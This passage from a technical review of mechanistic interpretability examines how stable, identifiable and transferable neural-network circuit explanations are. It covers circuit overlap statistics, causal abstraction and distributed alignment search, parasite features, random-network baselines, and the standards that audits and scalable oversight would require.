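To address the objection of phantom specialization, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.015, which means they agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

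### Explaining the disagreement

The overlap in Mahale's study is low mostly because the circuits differ in size. A third of them had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges cannot have an overlap above 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. Given the sizes Mahale lists, the median overlap would be only 5 per cent even if every larger circuit contained every smaller one. The observed 4 per cent is therefore little evidence that the circuits contain different edges.

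Circuit size also affects the statements. When Mahale compared only the dominant layers of circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1 per cent; for random circuits it was 38.2 per cent. The 27.1 per cent rate is better evidence of a real problem, since an auditor would still get a different answer from more than a quarter of pairs.

The kappa result is harder to interpret because many of the circuits may not perform the task. Accuracy rose from 51 per cent for the smallest circuits to 95 per cent for the largest, and 51 per cent is about what guessing achieves if an answer counts as right when the correct name outscores the other one. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

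Kappa stayed below 0.05 for the larger circuits too. But two unrelated circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on 90.5 per cent of prompts by chance, so at that accuracy kappa depends on a few errors. A low value shows that the circuits fail on different prompts, not that they reach their right answers in different ways. Chance agreement also weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts in the models above 70 million parameters, but two unrelated circuits with 90 per cent accuracy would agree on 82 per cent.

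Fixing the metric reduced disagreement between Mahale's statements from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent, more than fixing any of the other six choices. About half of the 7,561 circuits came from a metric called comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. A circuit can do well on this metric without being able to perform the task alone. Only 12 per cent came from sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do by itself and is closer to the tests in the other two studies.

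The choice of task explains much of the apparent conflict between Bayat Makou and colleagues and Rai and colleagues. Sequence completion is essentially the same task as copying, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways. Changing word frequency is also a milder intervention than adding a person to the story. The two papers also use different criteria, and the drop from common to rare words in Pythia-1.4b would probably count as a one-way failure in Rai and colleagues' test.

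The task explains less about Mahale's results. None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 Small transferred in both directions, which suggests that the prompts should matter. But fixing the prompt template reduced the disagreement between statements by less than one percentage point, perhaps because there were only two templates.

Overlap is a poor guide to behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes an EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in a hand-built IOI circuit and had a faithfulness of zero. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. To settle the remaining dispute, researchers would have to run transfer tests on circuits like Mahale's with the size and metric held fixed, which none of the three studies did.

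### Consistency and specificity

Even a circuit that is stable across prompts may reveal little about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, using five models. Each circuit contained the top 10 per cent of units, which were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the prompts.

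*Consistency* is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure *specificity*, they set a task's own circuit to zero, then did the same with the other tasks' circuits, and compared the drops in accuracy. These are the results with EAP-IG:

| Units | Median consistency | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
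| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The component circuits were consistent largely because the same components appeared for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. The neuron circuits were specific but varied so much between prompts that few neurons could be used to describe a task as a whole. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made from sparse autoencoder latents behaved much like the neuron circuits.

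There were exceptions. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on other tasks. Zeroing whole MLP blocks is also a severe intervention, but the researchers report that their conclusions held when they used average values instead.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different signal passed backwards through the network. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

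These results raise the possibility that any shared core consists of machinery the model needs for everything. Bayat Makou and colleagues partly address this concern. Their core contained disproportionately many previous-token heads in all five models and disproportionately many induction heads in the largest three. One would expect a copying mechanism to use both kinds of head.

### Reporting practices

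Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the discovery on at least 100 resamples of the prompts and reporting the average overlap and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their resampling results, only GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement meets this threshold, and its circuit had one edge under most settings. Resampling shows how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts, but not whether another metric or type of ablation would change it, so they also recommend varying the settings, including the strength of the corruption.

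*Consensus circuits* keep the edges that recur across settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies several pruning settings to one graph of edge scores and gives each edge a stability score, the share of settings under which it survives. Edges that survive under every setting form the core, others that survive under at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

The settings must not be nested. If three settings keep the top 100, 200 and 300 edges of one ranking, the consensus is just the top 100. Parekh avoids this by using separate thresholds for nodes and edges, so that some settings keep few nodes but many edges and others keep many nodes but few edges. In a patching test on 20 prompts, replacing the activations of the consensus nodes achieved 57 per cent of the effect of replacing those of every node that any setting had kept. Replacing the activations of the same number of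 random nodes achieved 20 per cent.

With this procedure, the result no longer depends on a single cut-off, but it still depends on the prompt, the corruption and the method that produced the scores. The label "noise" is also too strong. All the settings prune by influence, so weaker edges survive less often whether or not the model uses them.

Requiring an edge to appear in every run can also discard edges that matter. If a network has two routes to the same answer, and different runs of the discovery method keep different routes, the edges common to all runs will contain neither route. This may have happened in Pythia-1.4b, where the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, while those common to at least three recovered almost all of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running at least three extractions, or five for models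 with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

They also recommend testing each circuit on every condition and ablating all edges outside the circuit, including those that start at a selected component. Many studies leave those edges intact. In Pythia-1.4b, leaving them intact raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit looked almost complete.

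*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit will survive a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. The method combines results from 1,000 random deletions. Across 40 random seeds and 100 image classes, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. This largely solves the problem of randomness in the procedure, but even a circuit this stable can depend on the metric.

For prompts that use different mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping by edge score before averaging. This separated the variants well in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. In these tests, the researchers gave the method the number of variants, which an analyst would not normally know.

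Mahale's proposal concerns the conclusion drawn from a circuit instead of its edges. The analyst lists every defensible combination of settings, derives a statement from each resulting circuit by a fixed rule, and reports how often the most common statement occurs. A regulator could require, for example, 80 per cent agreement; in Mahale's study the most common statement accounted for only 41.1 per cent. The regulator would not have to decide which settings are right, but the percentage depends on which settings the analyst lists, and it counts every combination equally. Mahale's 95 per cent interval for the rate of disagreement is narrow, from 72.5 to 73.8 per cent, but it applies only to the settings in the grid.

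## Several explanations of one fixed network

Explanations can conflict even when the network, the behaviour and the test for a good explanation stay the same. These conflicts are different from those between circuits found with different prompts or settings, which might differ only because of those prompts or settings. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that much circuit research assumes each behaviour has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism, for example when a benchmark rewards the smallest circuit that does the task.

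Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux and colleagues applied this definition to explanations and tested whether they are identifiable in networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed.

### Listing every explanation

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR. They searched it in two ways.

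The first way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and kept those that got every answer right. They then went through each one layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted each unit's activations.

The second way starts from an algorithm, here a formula built from AND, OR and NOT, and looks for units that could hold its intermediate values. A match counted only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1, meaning every swap of internal states had the effect the formula predicted.

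| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit does the task? | 85 perfect circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network run? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where does the network run it? | 159 places for the two algorithms together |

The first search alone produced about 45,500 explanations. It also undercounts, because it never assigns a gate to a group of units.

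### What the counts contain

Some of these explanations differ only in cases that no input produces. In the XOR network with one OR unit and one AND unit, the output could be read as "OR and not AND" or as "OR differs from AND". These readings disagree only when OR is false and AND is true. We can create that case by combining hidden states from different inputs. If we take h₁ from the input (0, 0) and h₂ from (1, 1), then y = 0 − 2 = −2 and the network's answer is 0, which matches the first reading but not the second.

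Other explanations differ mainly in wording. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 56 candidate formulas, of which four aligned perfectly in twelve places. One of the four combines "at least one bit is on" with "not both are on". Another checks that "both are on" and "neither is on" are both false, which is the first formula with its intermediate values negated, using the same units. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so the four amount to two algorithms in six places. The second algorithm works out the XOR in the second hidden layer and then redundantly combines it with OR again.

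A network can also have several explanations because it contains redundant parts. Suppose a network contains two copies of the OR-and-AND pair and adds their scores. Each copy is a perfect circuit, and both are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them. If we delete one copy, the answers stay the same, but an accurate explanation of the original network would have to mention both.

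*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and distinguishes it from *underspecification*, where the evidence is too weak to separate the candidate explanations. It recommends restricting the class of explanations to reduce underspecification and using more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination.

### Size, training and task

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks, this time leaving out the densest circuits to keep it manageable. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Among networks with at least one explanation, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

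The number of candidate circuits grows even faster. A network of this shape has 10 connections with two units per layer and 40 with five, so the number of possible sets of connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. The results therefore show that the criteria don't exclude enough of the extra candidates to keep the number of passing circuits from growing, not that a randomly chosen circuit is more likely to work in a larger network.

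More thorough training did little to reduce the number of explanations. Training until the loss was 0.00001 or lower reduced the number of aligned algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit then had more interpretations, so the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate could have several explanations.

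Requiring one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate more effectively. The number fell as the network went from one gate to four, but did not change significantly beyond four. A plausible reason is that a network computing more gates has fewer spare components.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues take the interchangeable circuits they found in Pythia as a sign that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

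### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

The second search is a basic form of *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a complicated one. Under this theory, a network counts as running an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects, and IIA measures how often the effects match. Each swap takes the value a variable has on a *source* input and copies it into a run on a *base* input.

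The result depends on where we look for the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example that computes AND:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Consider a network that computes the AND of two bits. Its hidden layer (h₁, h₂) is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and its answer is 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. If h₁ stored the first bit, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would change the answer from 0 to 1. But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays at 0. If we rotate the hidden layer back, each coordinate holds one bit and every such swap gives the expected answer.

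*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The analyst chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. DAS then repeats these steps without changing the network:

1. Rotate the layer's activations for the base and the source.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
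4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's.

On one task, a network received two pairs of objects and had to say whether the pairs had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). Using DAS, an algorithm that compares each pair separately had an IIA of 100 per cent.

It also reached 100 per cent on a language task, for an algorithm with a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the supposed entailment variable could be split into representations of the two words. The network had apparently stored the words rather than the relation between them, so even a perfect IIA does not establish what a variable represents.

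### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. Any invertible map from activations to new coordinates would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom the test becomes empty: every network that meets five assumptions can be aligned perfectly with every algorithm for its task. The assumptions are:

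1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gets the task right.

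The proof builds a map for each layer in turn:

1. Give every activation vector that can already occur in this layer new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the vector. There are more than enough real numbers for this. Each coordinate then determines the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far.
2. Swapping a coordinate now produces a mixture of two vectors' coordinates, which never occurs without a swap. The mixture contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap.
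3. Find an unused activation vector that makes the rest of the network give this output, and translate the mixture into that vector.
4. If nothing is swapped, translating there and back has no effect, so the network gives its usual, correct answer.

For example, suppose two inputs have the coordinates (2, 2) and (3, 3). Copying the first coordinate of the second input into the first input gives (3, 2). If the algorithm outputs "yes" for (3, 2), the map translates (3, 2) into any unused vector that makes the network output "yes". The map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to output them.

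The OR-and-AND network violates the second assumption. Its hidden activations are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no map can make its hidden layer appear to store the first bit. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers almost always satisfy the assumption at the start of training.

#### Maps that can be learned

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with four objects, DAS with an ordinary rotation was much less successful in the third layer than in the first. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network being explained made its comparisons. The most complex maps exceeded 80 per cent IIA even on untrained networks.

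They then tried the task of naming who receives a gift, as in the example with Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent IIA on randomly initialized Pythia models, which cannot do the task, and high IIA on the two smallest trained models, which never learn it.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. But the proof needs this assumption only for runs in which nothing changes, and these are a minority of the runs that IIA tests.

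For an algorithm that stores the first of the four objects, IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia, linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, while an eight-layer map did so from the start of training. The linear maps' score is more informative because it changes as the model learns the task.

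The linear restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do store sequences that way. The restriction also still depends on the analyst's choice of labels, because the Othello probes showed that the same variable can look linear under one set of labels and non-linear under another.

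It does not exclude every false alignment either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with a unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n control the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 and the model outputs "is" for both.

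We can also describe the same layer with the coordinates u = g and v = n − g, which are an invertible linear map of g and n. For "man", v = 0. If we copy u from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence and keep v fixed, then g = 1 and n = v + g = 1, so the verb becomes "are". If we copy u from "man" into the "woman" sentence, then n = −3 and the verb stays singular. Gender seems to determine the number of the verb, although the model does not use gender.

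A rotation can't do this here, because replacing the component along any single direction in this plane raises n by at most 1, from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to make the verb plural. But since the gender unit has no outgoing weights, we can double its values without changing the model's function. A rotation can then raise n by 2, which makes the verb plural. Choosing between rotations and other linear maps therefore still involves a choice of basis, because what a rotation can do depends on how each direction is scaled.

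Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such an alignment a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups by a feature, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact and far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also create one.

They also found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. This method is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS, but in Pythia-1b it made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

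Llama 3.1 8B adding two-digit numbers is a more worrying case, because a researcher might reasonably expect the model to have a variable for carrying the one. Swaps in a plane found with the map raised or lowered the answer by ten, as predicted. But one direction in this plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, a single direction could do both.

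Removing the whole plane lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. This is good evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not depend on the plane, since other parts of the model may compensate.

### Complexity, new inputs and further tests

Another response is to allow non-linear maps but penalize complicated ones. The Pythia results give this some support, since simpler maps were enough later in training. But the analyst must then decide how much extra IIA justifies an extra layer in the map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the same argument about probes. Complexity can mean the number of layers, the number of units or the description length, so the analyst has to choose a measure as well as a penalty. The same problem arises for circuits, where Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is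 a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Testing a map on new inputs is a better way to detect a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, IIA was low.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* compares the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical system runs any program. The paper accepts that a network runs an algorithm if any map, however contrived, aligns the two, but argues that not every such claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a child can compare shapes and faces using a general algorithm for "same" and "different", the child should also be able to compare arrows.

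The analyst then has to decide which new cases belong to the task. New names clearly do, but new sentence structures or languages are less clear. A held-out test also doesn't rule out parasite features. Their effects persisted on held-out sentences and sums because the features rely on real regularities in the activations, which new examples of the same kind share.

The remaining response is to require several kinds of evidence. One is a comparison with a network known to lack the mechanism. The eight-layer map fails this test because it scores as well on an untrained Pythia as on a trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, including with partly trained networks and with networks in which only some blocks are reinitialized. Each comparison tests something different, so the analyst has to choose the relevant one.

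Ablation is another kind of evidence, but it can mislead when a network has backups. In the network with two copies of the OR-and-AND pair, removing either copy does not change the answers, though both contribute to the score. The analyst must also choose replacement values again and, when the tests disagree, decide which to believe.

### When a circuit is unique

Recent studies have examined when a network has only one circuit for a task. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained small networks on Boolean tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness, and wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity strongly predicted uniqueness, with simpler tasks producing more redundant circuits. This fits the earlier finding that networks computing several gates have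 fewer explanations for each gate.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) requires only that the smallest circuit have a unique size, not that the circuit itself be unique. The researchers trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and tested every set of hidden units in each. A set passed if swapping its activations had the predicted effect more than 90 per cent of the time. All the networks were perfectly accurate, but the smallest passing set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Each network has only one minimum size by definition, but several sets may have that size, and a different threshold could change the minimum.

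In pretrained language models, whether an explanation is unique may vary between questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined the groups of neurons that an analyst would report for natural-language questions in three model families, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. The study searched only within each reported group, so it could not detect alternatives elsewhere in the model.

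Whether an explanation is unique also depends on the level of description. We can say that the OR-and-AND network computes "OR and not AND", or that it counts the bits that are on and subtracts twice the carry. Both descriptions pass all six possible swaps, and they conflict only if we insist on one level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the analyst has to fix this level in advance. If two networks counted as having the same interpretation whenever some level of description made them match, networks with the same outputs would nearly always match, however differently they worked.

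## What invariance a trustworthy explanation should show

Few mechanistic explanations would survive a change of basis, analysis settings, seed and architecture all at once, and most don't need to. The changes an explanation has to survive depend on what it is about. For example, an explanation of how one network adds numbers can still be right if a second network adds them differently, but an explanation of how language models in general add them can't.

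| The conclusion stays the same when we... | Claims that need this |
|---|---|
| rewrite the network without changing its function | Any claim about how a network works |
| repeat the analysis with other defensible settings | Any claim about a particular network, including a safety audit |
| retrain the network from another seed | Claims about what a given design and dataset produce |
| change the architecture | Claims about how language models, or networks in general, do a task |

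### Checking each standard

The easiest check is to rewrite the network without changing its outputs. A researcher can apply a random rotation to the residual stream, build the inverse rotation into the weights and run the analysis again. A statement that no longer holds, such as "coordinate 138 is unusually large", may still help an engineer compress that particular model, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

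When defensible analyses of one network disagree, the researcher can still report the range of their results, as Mahale proposes for circuits. This range matters most for claims of absence, because one sound analysis can show that a model has a mechanism, but an auditor who says the model lacks it is assuming that every other defensible analysis would also find nothing.

More data will not always narrow the spread. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways a finding can go wrong. The estimate may be noisy, no candidate explanation may fit well, several may fit equally well, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the claim is about. Extra data mainly helps with noise. When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

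Recurrence across seeds is a probability. Shi, Han and colleagues call agreement reliable if two independently trained models meet a chosen criterion with at least a high probability fixed in advance. Few studies train enough networks to establish this. If a mechanism appears in all of n independent runs, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its probability of appearing in a run is 0.05^(1/n), which is 55 per cent for five seeds, 72 per cent for nine and 94 per cent for fifty.

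Claims about language models in general are hard to support because the models researchers can study are not a representative sample. Companies and laboratories built most of them for their own purposes. Trott compares the problem to one in cognitive science, which long drew conclusions about human minds from English speakers in Western industrialized countries.

A conclusion can pass a demanding check and still fail an easier one. For example, a faulty method that attributes every behaviour to the early layers would give the same result for every seed and architecture. The analysis itself therefore still needs to be checked, even when its results recur.

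### Whether oversight needs recurrence

By these standards, an auditor of one deployed model needs a conclusion that survives rewriting and reanalysis, but it need not survive retraining. Bali and colleagues disagree, calling robustness across model instances an essential prerequisite for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. They argue that without this robustness, the circuits researchers report may be accidents of one training run.

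Their main example is a model trained on data about a disease. They argue that nobody should treat its circuits as an account of the disease unless the same circuits appear in models trained from several initializations. This is reasonable, but even recurrence is not enough to support a claim about the disease. If all the scans of sick patients came from one hospital, models trained from every seed might learn to recognize that hospital's scanner. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, say that a mechanism found in a model is only a source of hypotheses about the world, which researchers have to test with independent evidence.

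The argument for requiring an explanation to recur across seeds is weaker when the claim is about one particular model. If a deployed model has a circuit that no other seed would have produced, the circuit still affects what that model does, and an auditor needs to know about it. A circuit may fail to recur because the networks differ or because the analysis is unreliable, and only repeating the analysis on the same network can separate these two causes. A strict requirement would also be hard to meet because, as Trott notes, most models have no publicly available versions trained from other seeds.

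Bali and colleagues have a stronger case when an auditor wants to reuse a result. A monitor that reads one attention head may stop working after the developer retrains the model, so the explanation has to hold for the versions the developer will deploy. If the developer only fine-tunes the model, the relevant check is against the fine-tuned version, and training with fifty new seeds would provide little evidence about it.

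### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate about cause and effect.

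On this view, a researcher first states three things:

1. which questions about the network the explanation should answer, including questions about interventions;
2. which explanations are candidates;
3. how to score a wrong answer.

The researcher then applies the same method to B networks that lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

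If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 of them.

In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, with better than chance accuracy. But they didn't do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings, and random layers preserve it, so the probes' success in the other layers is not evidence that BERT computes parts of speech.

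A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomized only the layers after them. Probes for the latitude and longitude of place names explained about 45 per cent of the variance using the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. This comparison shows that the trained layers add something to the embeddings, whereas a comparison with a fully random network would have shown only that training matters.

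A low p-value rules out only the kind of network used as a baseline. Suppose a researcher tests whether a network uses the Pizza algorithm by fitting the Pizza formula to its logits. A network that uses the Clock algorithm would easily fit better than random networks, because the two formulas overlap so much. A better baseline is a network built to run the Clock algorithm.

### Deciding that two networks share an explanation

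Any claim that an explanation recurs across networks needs a rule for when two networks have the same explanation. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose one in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call a network an *implementation* of an explanation if the explanation correctly describes it. Two explanations are *interpretively equivalent* if they have the same implementations.

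Their test for this, called Congruity, compares two networks without spelling out the explanation of either:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the behaviour.
2. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other.
3. Record how often the first network is closer to one of its own variants than to the second network.
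4. Do the same for the second network.

If the networks share an explanation, each should be closer to its own variants about half the time. Congruity is 1 − |s − 1|, where s is the sum of the two frequencies. It is 1 if both frequencies are 0.5, 0.4 if both are 0.8, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and produced 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups.

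They then compared language models on the task with Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. If such results hold up, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to a model almost twenty times its size.

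The test has some weaknesses. Researchers must already know which components matter to make the variants. Here they relied on circuits that others had found, so the comparison depends on the choices behind those circuits. In the formal definition of distance, the linear map may rotate activations but not lengthen them, so doubling a network's activations and halving the next weights would make it look different from the original.

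A perfect Congruity score can also be misleading. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical, while the second network's are scattered widely around them. The first network is then always closer to its own variants than to the other network's, while the second never is. The two frequencies, 1 and 0, add up to 1, so Congruity is 1 even though the distances separate the networks perfectly. Reporting the frequencies separately would avoid this.

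Trott lists five axes along which parts of two models may correspond, rather than looking for a single rule. Trott borrows this approach from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical.

| Axis | Two parts correspond if they... |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | are in the same layer or at the same relative depth |
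| Relational | connect to other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of weight or activation space |

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m track noun phrases. The head numbers are arbitrary and can't carry over to another model, but the function might, and so might the layer. Of the axes along which two models can correspond, Trott treats function as the minimal standard and the others as additional evidence. Induction heads are the best candidate so far, since they correspond on the first four axes. The configurational axis, which compares locations in weight space, needs care because a rotation can change a head's location without changing what it does.

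Hu and colleagues are more concerned with how researchers reach an explanation in the first place. They point out that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and then distinguish five questions:

1. Is the neuron, feature, circuit or larger pattern under study the right thing to explain the behaviour?
2. Does the network use the information it contains?
3. What job does each part do?
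4. How do the parts depend on each other?
5. What stays the same across conditions and networks?

People often mistake the effect of disabling one part of a system for a measure of what that part does on its own. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops the bird from singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came from disrupting regions downstream. Similarly, in language models, later parts can partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the network as well as on the head.

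Answering the fifth question can mean revisiting the first. Hu and colleagues suggest that if the individual parts vary between networks but the algorithm recurs, the algorithm may be the better level for the explanation.

### What a coarser description loses

A researcher who keeps moving to coarser descriptions will always find one that recurs across networks, because the coarsest description is just the task. Modular addition illustrates the drawback of this approach.

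| Description | Networks it fits | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The Pizza with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | Model A and few others | Which sums fail when we delete one circle |
| The Pizza | Networks that add the embeddings and use the midpoint | Low logits for inputs nearly opposite on a circle |
| A sum of cosines at several frequencies | Clocks and Pizzas alike | Which wrong answers come closest, once we know the frequencies |
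| Addition modulo 59 | Every network that does the task | Only the right answers |

The last row, in the terms of the vision scientist David Marr, states what the network computes and leaves out the algorithm.

This is why Sun and Toneva want the analyst to fix the level of description in advance. They also prove that for any two networks with the same outputs, there is a third network that both original explanations describe. This third network runs the other two side by side and averages their outputs.

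*Interpretive compression* measures how coarse an explanation is by the largest distance between any two of its implementations. An upper bound on the difference between two explanations is the sum of their compressions, the distance between the networks' representations and several error terms. When the explanations are coarse, this bound is large, so it doesn't guarantee that they are similar even if the representations are identical.

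*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a criterion that would pick the level automatically. It groups together histories of a system that lead to the same predictions about its future. These groups, called *causal states*, form the smallest description that predicts as well as the full details. For example, a network that reads bits and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd has two causal states, odd and even.

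This answer is unique, but if "future" means only the network's outputs, every network that does the task gets the same one. The criterion would give a single explanation to all 30 parity networks described earlier, even though they needed between two and four units to carry the parity answer. To tell them apart, the analyst has to choose some internal activity that the description must also predict.

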